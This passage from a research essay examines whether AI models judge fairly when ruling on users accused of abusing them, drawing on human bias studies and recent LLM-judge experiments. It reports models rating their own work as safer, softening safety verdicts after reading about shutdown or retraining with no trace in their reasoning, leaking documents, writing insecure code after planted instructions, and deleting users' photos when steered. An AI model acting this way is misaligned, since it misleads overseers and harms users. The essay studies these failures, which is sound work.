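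About 60 percent of the 22 bystanders were still willing to punish a player who shared less than half. If the player gave nothing, the bystanders spent an average of 14 points to take away 42 of the player's. In further games, the people hurt by the selfish choice punished much more heavily than bystanders did.

This fits Locke's view that passion makes people punish too harshly, but it doesn't establish that the victims did. The bystanders' penalties were mild enough that selfish players still came out slightly ahead, so perhaps the bystanders punished too little. The punishers also knew for certain who had done what, so the experiment didn't test whether victims are more likely to convict an innocent person. That is the greater worry when Claude has to decide whether a rude user was being cruel.

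Later studies have not always found that victims are harsher than bystanders. The psychologist Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave more options to people who had received an unfair offer, including compensation for themselves with no penalty for the other player. Most preferred to be compensated, even when punishing was free. They chose harsher options when deciding on behalf of someone else. Another experiment, with ten simple games, found that many bystanders did not punish impartially either.

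These results may differ because the Zurich victims could respond to an unfair split only by punishing it. If so, that supports letting Claude end a chat, because a target that can leave may have less reason to punish, although nobody has shown this for models.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The strongest evidence on pay comes from a field experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer.

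The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

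Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was about 59 percent. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

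Because the changes in Gujarat came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the measurements might have been enough even if factories had still chosen their auditors. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that independent appointment works on its own. The misreporting also looks different from the bias of Moore's agents, who seem to have believed their own figures, because an auditor who repeatedly writes down a number just under the limit probably knows it is false.

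### Agencies that judge their own cases

Bias is harder to measure in a real tribunal because nobody assigns cases to it at random. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had won against 90 percent of defendants in contested cases before its own judges since October 2010, but only 69 percent in federal court. Many critics took this as a sign that the agency's judges favoured their employer.

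The legal scholar Urska Velikonja re-examined the question in 2017 by looking at which cases went to court and which went to the agency's own judges. The agency often chose the forum, and some kinds of case went almost entirely to its own judges. These included actions against companies that had failed to file required reports, and requests to bar people from the industry after a court had already ruled against them. The agency would rarely lose such cases in either forum. After accounting for differences between cases, Velikonja found no robust link between the forum and the outcome.

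This weakens the 90 percent figure as evidence of bias but can't prove the judges were impartial. The cases may have differed in ways the records don't show, and defendants who expected to lose before an agency judge may have settled on worse terms. The same problem would arise if Anthropic published how often it upheld complaints of cruelty to Claude. A rate of 95 percent might mean the reviewers favoured the model, or that only blatant cases reached them. To find out which, someone would have to send similar cases to judges with a stake and judges without one.

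### What may carry over to AI systems

The finding that seems most likely to carry over to AI models is that judges can be biased without knowing it. Moore and colleagues' agents gave sincere answers about their own bias and were wrong by millions of dollars, which is a further reason to give little weight to a model's own account of its motives. Warnings also have a poor record with people, and the easiest step for a developer is to add an instruction to be impartial. It is an open question whether such an instruction works on models. The human studies can't settle it, but they are a reason to test the instruction before relying on it.

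The auditors in the first experiment shifted their judgments after reading a line about whom they worked for. A business gives its model much the same information when it writes "you are the airline's customer-service assistant". If roles affect models as they affect people, a model could favour the airline even though it earns no salary and gains nothing from doing so.

Control over who appoints the judge may matter even more for AI than it did in Gujarat. Suppose a company tries five models as judges of customer complaints and keeps the one that rejects the most. This selection produces a judge lenient toward the company even if no model has an incentive to please it or any information about the comparison. A factory could have done the same by trying auditors until it found a lenient one, but testing models costs far less and leaves no rejected auditors who might complain.

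Anger is the least certain part of the comparison between people and models. The victims in Zurich had lost real money, and the researchers' questionnaires suggested that negative emotions partly motivated the punishments. Models may not react as people do, so the human results give little guidance on whether a target model would be too harsh or too lenient.

Human auditors can lose their licence, savings or reputation, and that risk presumably makes some of them behave better. A model can't be fined and doesn't have to face colleagues after a scandal, so penalties have to fall on the company that built or deployed it. That company may itself benefit from the biased verdicts.

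## Evidence from AI models that judge with a stake

Developers use LLM judges to rank models, check other models' work and pick training examples. A judge therefore often scores its own output, and researchers have spent several years measuring how fairly it does so.

The experiments cover four effects. In self-preference, a model rates its own output higher than equally good output from others, even when it isn't told who wrote what. In a label effect, the score changes because the judge is told the work is its own. In self-attribution bias, a model rates an action as safer or better because it appears as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. In the fourth effect, a judge may change its verdict after reading what will happen to the model it is judging. A remedy for one effect may do nothing for another. Removing labels, for example, doesn't help if the judge rates its own style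 higher.

### Self-preference

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models recognized and favoured their own summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favoured them, which suggested that models preferred the text because it was theirs.

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Later researchers dealt with this by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the competing answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noticed a problem with this method in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If a model gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it will then also have trouble judging other answers. It may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

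To measure self-preference, researchers first recorded how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the better answer the same, and measured the probability again. The judge's real self-preference is the first probability minus the second, which is zero if the judge chooses the wrong answer equally often whoever wrote it.

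On a set of maths problems, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34 percent of the time, so only about 20 points of the 54 were self-preference. The original finding held up even less well. On one of the two collections of news articles from the 2024 study, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47 percent of the time and other models' inferior summaries 70 percent of the time, so if anything it was biased against itself.

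Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported came from judges' uncertainty. The remaining tenth varied by model. The larger Qwen models kept a clear preference for their own answers on several tests, while many smaller models showed none. The results were similar, though less precise, when the team used only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge. This reduces the concern that another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own.

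Giving judges precise criteria might remove the remaining bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for an answer. Some criteria were objective enough for a program to check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. For each of 12 judges, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed an answer that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

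On programming problems, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as an unrelated model's, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. But 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct, so this mistake could still be fairly rare even when it judged its own code. GPT-5's ratio fell when the comparison was limited to code of similar difficulty, but mostly stayed well above 1. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was statistically clear for only two judges.

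Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with more than 48,000 criteria written by people. They had no program to determine the right answers, so they compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five models. Self-preference raised one small model's score by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points. Judges were more likely to overrate themselves on communication than on accuracy.

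That last result is relevant when Claude ends a chat. No program can check whether Claude really tried to redirect the user, which is a question about Claude's own communication. If Claude overrated its attempt, that would count against the user.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in more recent models. Eight models each answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by a third of a place for a small Qwen model and up to almost three places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The bias was about half as large in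 200 simulated consultations with patients.

This is compatible with the finding that most apparent self-preference is uncertainty. Roytburg's team showed the same judge answers from different models, while Ansari's team had different judges rate the same answer. A model presumably writes the kind of answer its training has led it to rate highly, so it will tend to rate that kind of answer highly as a judge too. Similarly, a doctor who believes in early surgery will recommend it and approve when colleagues do, but that isn't judging their own case. It is also unclear whether the other seven judges were right, because physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

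Much self-preference therefore looks more like consistent taste than loyalty. This doesn't help a user with a complaint much. If Claude wrote a preachy reply because its training favours preachy replies, both it and a fresh copy of Claude will probably consider the reply a fair attempt at redirection.

### Labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, designed a task in which writing style could not reveal which model had produced a response. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as a character or an event, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

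When the judges weren't told who had chosen a set, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. But some models chose sets that nearly every judge rated highly, and some judges gave higher scores overall. The KAIST team adjusted for both and left out two judges that gave almost every set about the same score. The average advantage for a judge's own sets then fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, so leaving them out made a difference. However, a more flexible analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

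In a second experiment, a label described each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false, and the judges had earlier given the sets similar scores. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of who had chosen them.

Six of the ten judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's, than they had without a label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of sets labelled as its own. GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's, by about a third of a point. GPT-5.5's pattern comes closest to what a user should worry about, because it was harsher towards another party without favouring itself, although that party was also a model and the test involved no accusations.

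Other results suggest that the effect of labels is small and depends on the task. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that naming the model behind each answer made judges slightly less partial to their own answers, possibly because a model may not connect a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

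Developers can often prevent label effects by leaving the labels off, but this is harder when the dispute is about abuse of a model. The transcript itself shows an AI assistant being insulted, and a judge that is also an AI assistant may respond as if it were the target, even without a label.

### Self-attribution

When Claude decides whether to end a chat, it reviews a conversation in which it wrote every second turn, rather than a labelled transcript. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar arrangement in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

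In one study, ten models rated how risky or how correct an action was, such as changing a program or sending an email. Each action was presented in two versions that differed only in where it appeared. In one, the user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user asked about it afterwards.

Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, instructions planted in a program's files led a model to write insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own earlier work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme shifts in the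 opposite direction, where a model rated an action as riskier when it appeared as its own, were five to ten times rarer.

The bias was larger for bad work than for good work, so it made models worse at telling the two apart. The researchers measured this ability on a scale where 1 means ratings perfectly separate working code from broken code and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ratings in a new conversation scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when models rated code from an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help.

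Telling a model outright that it had written the code usually changed its ratings by no more than half a point out of 10. The label effects in the KAIST findings were also around half a point or smaller, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Whether the model had actually done the work mattered much more. The bias was strongest when it had, and often vanished when the researchers put another model's code into its turn. A developer who tests a judge only on stock examples may therefore miss the problem.

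Khullar and colleagues also found that after choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question, models rated that answer more favourably than before. This is some evidence that a model which has already called a user abusive may stick to that verdict.

These results may not apply fully to ending a chat, because the models were rating code and emails after short exchanges, not deciding who was to blame for a long quarrel. If the bias carries over, Claude will tend to overlook its own part in provoking a user. A simple remedy is for the developer to move the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. The new instance of Claude is not independent of the first, but this evidence suggests it is a better judge than the one that took part in the argument.

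### Stated consequences

None of these judges had been told that anything depended on their verdicts. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when judges are told that their verdicts have consequences.

The team collected 1,520 answers to questions from three standard tests and fixed them before any judging began. Some were clearly safe, some clearly harmful, and some were refusals to answer. The rest were borderline or subtly misleading. One, for example, accurately described which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, but left out any safety advice. Three judges then labelled every answer safe or unsafe four times. The first time, they read nothing about consequences. The other three times, they read one of these announcements:

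- Models with consistently low scores would have to undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low scores would be permanently shut down.
- Models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users.

This made 18,240 judgments in total. To measure the effect of an announcement, the researchers used the *verdict shift*, the change in the percentage of answers that a judge flags as unsafe:

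$$\Delta V = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{told}} - U_{\text{not told}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, and each *U* is the number the judge flagged as unsafe, one with the announcement and one without. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient.

The result that Gupta and colleagues emphasize comes from DeepSeek-R1-32B, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It judged 150 borderline answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a model from the US company Meta. It flagged 23.3 percent of them as unsafe after reading an announcement that high-scoring models would go out to millions of users, compared with 33.1 percent without the announcement. This verdict shift of −9.8 points means that about 15 more answers passed as safe.

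The model's written reasoning never mentioned the stakes, according to a search of 4,560 judgments for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence". Someone checking the reasoning for bias would therefore have seen nothing wrong. However, the team searched only this judge's reasoning, and a search for set phrases can miss a paraphrase. It is also a little surprising that a word as common as "consequence" never appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the search itself is worth rechecking.

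It is tempting to conclude that the judges were acting out of self-interest, but the experiment doesn't show this. DeepSeek's model was judging Llama's answers, and the announcements threatened or rewarded the model under judgment, not the judge. (One of the other judges, Qwen2.5-72B, did rate some safe answers that it had written itself, but the 9.8-point fall has nothing to do with those.)

The sizes of the shifts are also wrong for a judge that fears shutdown. On the same borderline answers, the threat of shutdown moved DeepSeek-R1-32B by only 2.3 points. The threat of retraining moved it by 7.1, and the promise of wider use by 9.8. (The paper's closing discussion attributes the largest fall to the shutdown threat, but its detailed results do not.)

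The researchers had expected the promise to make judges stricter, because passing an unsafe model would expose millions of people to it. The promised reward instead made them more lenient, which fear of shutdown can't explain. The judges may be inclined to help whichever model they are judging, and a pass both saves that model from shutdown and earns it more users. Or they may soften their verdicts whenever a prompt sounds important. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test an irrelevant announcement of similar length, which would have shown how much any added text changes the verdicts.

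The leniency was also less consistent than the main result suggests. On the two safety tests, the average shifts for each judge and announcement were between −2.2 and −3.5 points. The team counted 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but about ten of those showed no change. On the third test, which covers general questions, the judge DeepSeek-V3 became stricter about refusals. It flagged 66 percent of them as unsafe after the shutdown threat, up from 55 percent.

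The study does show that a sentence about consequences can change an LLM judge's verdicts on borderline cases, possibly with no sign of this in its reasoning. Developers should therefore keep such information from any model that judges users. For example, it would be unwise to tell a reviewing model that ending chats protects other models' welfare or that bans cost the company revenue.

Some researchers also suspect that models might judge other models leniently to protect them, but Khullar and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis.

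### Severity towards users

All four effects concern how leniently or harshly models judge the work and actions of models. None of the experiments tested how a model judges a person accused of abusing it, and no published experiment seems to have done so.

A judge that is lenient towards models could be harsh towards users, because the two sides of a quarrel often share the blame. If it overlooks the assistant's mistakes, it will probably blame the user for more of the quarrel. But a model could overrate its own code and still readily forgive an insult, especially if its developer had trained it to be patient.

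*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. A scripted user asked for help with a harmless task and became steadily more abusive over five messages. Eight assistants each had 48 of these conversations. By the last message, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the exchange over, with no offer to resume, in 24 of its conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, and Claude Fable 5 in none. Claude objected to the user's tone in 47 conversations and left its offer of help open in all 48, but it did visible work on the task in only seven.

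The assistants had no tool for closing the chat, so Guey and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote. They also didn't ask the assistants what should happen to the user. An assistant might end a conversation over an insult but recommend no penalty, or continue it and recommend a ban. The large differences between companies' models do suggest that a finding about one model's severity would not apply to all of them.

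In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied 25 models with public weights and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, anger and other unpleasant things. This signal rose when a user insulted the model. It rose about half as much when users aimed the same words at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". For each of the three kinds of insult tested, the signal was lower in at least 22 of the 25 models when the insult was aimed at the user instead of the model.

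These models therefore process an insult differently depending on whom it targets. A model would need to do this to judge its own mistreatment differently from other people's, but the finding doesn't show whether its verdicts differ. Tagliabue and colleagues also artificially strengthened the signal in three Qwen models that they had specially trained for the task. The models then chose to delete things such as a user's photos or a model's weights in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with at most 5 percent without the change. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that an ordinary insult strengthens the signal enough to affect behaviour, or that a model would retaliate against the person responsible.

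### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would give an AI judge four versions of a transcript in which a user abuses a helper. The versions would differ only in how they identify the helper: as the judge itself, as a different AI model, as a human support worker, or not at all.

Real conversations would make the best raw material. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) audited 777,453 conversations between people and 25 chatbots and found that insults and threats tend to build up over a conversation, so the judge should read whole conversations and not single messages. It also found that content filters can detect toxic words but can't distinguish those aimed at the assistant from requests for toxic text, so people would have to check which conversations are selected.

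The experimenters would then edit each transcript so that it made sense for any victim, for example by changing "useless machine" to "useless". Some transcripts should show obvious cruelty and some innocent frustration, but most should be borderline, because Gupta and colleagues found the largest shifts in borderline cases.

For each transcript, the judge would decide whether the user had been needlessly cruel, which penalty would be fair, and whether the helper was partly to blame. Guilt and penalty should be separate questions because a model might reach fair verdicts and still punish too harshly, or the reverse.

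The table gives some invented results, as the percentage of users that the judge finds guilty, and what each pattern would suggest.

| Victim is the judge | Victim is another model | Victim is a human | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | The victim's identity makes no difference |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | The judge is harsher when it is the victim |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | The judge plays down its own mistreatment |
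| 50% | 50% | 40% | The judge sides with AI models in general |
| 40% | 40% | 55% | The judge treats cruelty to people as worse |

The most important comparison is between the judge and another model as the victim. Comparing the judge only with a human would be misleading, because many people think insulting a person is worse than insulting a chatbot, and a model's verdicts could reflect that view without any bias about itself. The version with no named helper would show where a gap came from. If the judge convicted more users when it was the victim than when the victim was unidentified, it would be judging more harshly on its own behalf.

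A harsher verdict may be correct, so a group of people should read the same transcripts without knowing who the helper was. The experimenters could then count how often the judge convicted users whom nearly all the readers had cleared, since those users have the most to lose from a biased judge.

The test would need about 470 borderline transcripts, a large but reasonable number. That would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a net shift of five percentage points if 15 percent of verdicts changed in one direction or the other when the victim was the judge instead of another model. With four versions of each transcript and five repetitions to average out randomness, each judge would make 9,400 judgments, about half as many as Gupta's team collected from three judges.

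Labels alone might be too weak to reveal a bias, because they had little effect on the ratings in the self-attribution study. A second part of the experiment should therefore have the judge play the helper in a live conversation with a scripted abusive user, then give its verdict in the same conversation. A fresh copy would judge the same transcript in a new conversation. If the first judge were consistently harsher, taking part in the argument would be the likely cause, but it would be unclear whether the insults or the judge's own replies were responsible.

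A model might recognize that it is being tested and judge more carefully than it would with a real user. A developer could also train a model to pass this test without making it fairer in general, so the experimenters should keep some transcripts secret. Outsiders could run both parts through the paid access that most developers sell, so users would not have to rely on a company's word about its own product. They would need to repeat the test for each new model, because a change in training could introduce a new bias.

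## Sending the decision to someone independent

Nobody has yet run that experiment, so no developer knows how fairly its model judges a user accused of abusing the model. A developer can send the decision to someone else without waiting for the result. This helps only if the new reviewer is independent, which is harder to arrange with AI models than one might expect.

### Four tests

A reviewer is independent of a party if it passes four tests:

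- It has different interests, so it gains nothing when the party wins.
- It makes different errors, so it is unlikely to repeat the party's mistake.
- It controls its own evidence, meaning that it can get the whole record and not only what the party chooses to send.
- The party can't appoint, reward or dismiss it according to how it decides.

A reviewer can pass one test and fail another. Two radiologists who learned from the same mislabelled scans may both miss a tumour, even though neither has a stake in the diagnosis. A judge whose job is secure for life can still get a case wrong if the police hand over only half the file.

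When Anthropic bans a user for cruelty to Claude, both Claude, as the target, and Anthropic, which imposed the ban, have an interest in the dispute. Several of the designs in the table address Claude's interest but not Anthropic's. Anthropic is assumed to run or pay for every design in the table except the outside body.

| Who decides | Different interests? | Different errors? | Controls its own evidence? | Secure from Anthropic? |
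|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with the victim's identity hidden | Partly | No | Only if software sends the full chat | No |
| Another Claude model | Partly | Somewhat | Only if software sends the full chat | No |
| A model from another family | Mostly | Fewer than one would hope | Only if software sends the full chat | No, if Anthropic picks it |
| A mixed panel without Claude's relatives | Mostly | Somewhat more | Only if software sends the full chat | No, if Anthropic picks it |
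| Anthropic's staff | Not from Anthropic's | Probably | Yes, if they can open the chat | No |
| An outside appeal body | Yes | Probably | Only if Anthropic cooperates | Mostly |

### Hiding who was insulted

The easiest change is to hide the victim's identity from the judge. Software replaces "Claude" with "the assistant" throughout the transcript, removes the company's name, and gives the result to a fresh copy of the model in a new conversation. Removing the names keeps them from biasing the judgment. The new conversation should also reduce the model's tendency to excuse its own earlier turns.

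Hiding names takes almost no effort and is worth doing in any design, but it isn't enough by itself. The judge can still see that someone insulted an AI assistant, and it may find the assistant's style familiar. A developer could have another program paraphrase the assistant's replies, but their tone is part of the evidence. If Claude lectured a frustrated user, a neutral paraphrase would remove the lecture, and the user would lose their best defence. The judge also has the same weights as the target model, so it will probably approve of the same kinds of reply.

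### Another model from the same developer

Anthropic already detects violations by Claude's users with "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models", each of which checks for a particular kind of violation during the conversation (*EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). The report predates the ban on cruelty to models, so it is unclear whether any of these models now checks for cruelty. If one does, a model related to the target is the first to flag a suspected violation.

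A model from the same family as the AI in a dispute may be partial even if it isn't involved itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that models favour answers from their own family even when they did not write them. The researchers tested four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each judge compared two families' answers to the same prompt twice, with the order reversed the second time. This produced 9,312 judgments in total.

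A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 percent from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The Yi judge favored Yi's answers by the same amount. Llama's preference for its own answers was the smallest, at 3.4 points, and Gemma's was the largest, at 8.4. If one only compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi looks neutral because its answers were weaker.

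The preference did not shrink when the team accounted for which answers human readers thought were better. This check is rough, because the two readers agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the preference by 61 percent. But better writing may also be more predictable, so this does not establish that familiarity causes the preference.

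These models were fairly old and were rating helpful answers, not deciding who was to blame in a dispute. Still, another Claude model might well find Claude's replies more reasonable than an outsider would. Anthropic could also replace that model if the model cleared too many or too few users.

### A model from another family

A model from another company belongs to a different family, but it may still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

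Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the two models always go wrong on the same items. Pairs from different families averaged 0.39, not much below the 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

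Gemini may therefore be a worse check on Claude's mistakes than you would expect from another company's model. If Claude misread dry humour as cruelty, Gemini might misread it too, even if it had no tendency to take Claude's side against a user.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families on questions with known answers, looking for pairs that failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. Judges that shared more failures with a model also tended to endorse its wrong answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.5 on one set of questions and slightly lower on another. One possible cause of the shared errors is that developers train some models on the output of others, which can pass mistakes from one company's models to another's. A developer looking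 for an outside model to check Claude should therefore measure which models share Claude's errors, rather than choose by brand.

Using another company's model also creates new problems. Its developer competes with Anthropic and might benefit if Claude looked unreasonable, though it would gain very little from a single user's case. Anthropic would have to send a private conversation to a competitor. More importantly, the reviewer would have little independence if Anthropic chose the model, wrote its instructions and could drop it at any time.

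### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of models seems an obvious improvement, because several judges can outvote one judge's odd mistake. How much it helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* judges' errors all have the same variance σ², a measure of how much they vary, and that each pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is:

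$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

If *m* judges erred independently, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli also asked the nine judges to choose the better of two answers, and on this task ρ was 0.44. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, about 2.3 here, as *n* grows.

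Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the human majority used as the standard was not always clearly right. Keeping only the best judge from each family left the panel with 1.93 effective votes. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent.

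In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, each chose the better answer more than 90 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, found a similar problem in a panel of 21 judge set-ups, some of which used models from the same family.

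| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The panel of eleven had the highest number of effective votes because the small models rarely made the same mistakes as the leading ones. But the small models also made many more mistakes, and the panel was less accurate than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent. On a separate test of safety judgments, where the leading models had little advantage, the panel of eleven was right 71.3 percent of the time and the three leading models 68.0 percent. That difference could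 easily be chance, since the test had only 300 questions. Disputes about cruelty probably resemble the safety test more, because reasonable people disagree about them.

The panel should exclude models from the same family as the target model. A few judges that share a weakness can decide close votes, and Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between judges can fall even as such a group makes the majority less reliable. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel belonged to the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5 percent of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families represented. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these differences, because some judges often chose whichever answer they read first.

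A developer could build a mixed panel for Claude's disputes by excluding every Claude model, testing the remaining candidates on cases with agreed answers, and giving less weight to those that share Claude's errors. In Kuai and colleagues' tests, giving less weight to such judges, and to judges that duplicated one another, improved accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote.

This would not remove a bias that all the models shared. If AI models in general sympathized with an insulted AI assistant, every member of the panel might lean the same way, and a correlation calculated from questions about grammar or products would not reveal it. To detect the bias, the developer would need to compare the panel's verdicts with people's verdicts on some of the same disputes.

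### Hearing both sides without being talked round

The user may have an explanation that the transcript doesn't contain, so a reviewer should hear from them. But models often give way when someone argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Each model gave a verdict and then received up to ten messages challenging it. In some trials, the messages followed a script that expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In others, another AI model read the conversation and adapted its arguments to it.

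Repeating the false claim about the three reviewers changed 19 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the task. The AI persuader changed 62 to 91 percent. Asking again with trivial changes and no pressure altered only 2 to 9 percent, depending on the judge.

Where there was a known right answer, most changes of verdict were away from it, 56 to 63 percent under scripted pressure and 70 percent under the AI persuader. The scripted-pressure figures are roughly what we would expect from judges that were right about 60 percent of the time and changed their minds at random. So these judges may not have been especially drawn to wrong answers, but they didn't use the challenges to correct themselves either.

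The researchers chose borderline cases. When they used an ordinary sample for one task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the AI persuader was as successful as before. They did not test people under the same pressure, so human reviewers might also change their verdicts. The results are still relevant to appeals because a banned user can ask a chatbot to write a persuasive one.

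The target model may be persuasive too. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded another copy of itself to change its verdict in 70 percent of trials, and other companies' models in 47 percent. Grok 4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, succeeding in 19 percent of trials with a copy of itself and 36 percent with other companies' models. A copy of Claude may therefore be a particularly bad reviewer if Claude is allowed to defend its conduct.

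The writer Rohit Krishnan ran 150 simulated audits that look more like an appeal, and described them in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* One AI model made a decision, such as certifying a product for release, with slightly less evidence than the rules required. Another model audited the decision and privately recorded a verdict. In most trials, the first model could then explain its decision before the auditor gave a final verdict.

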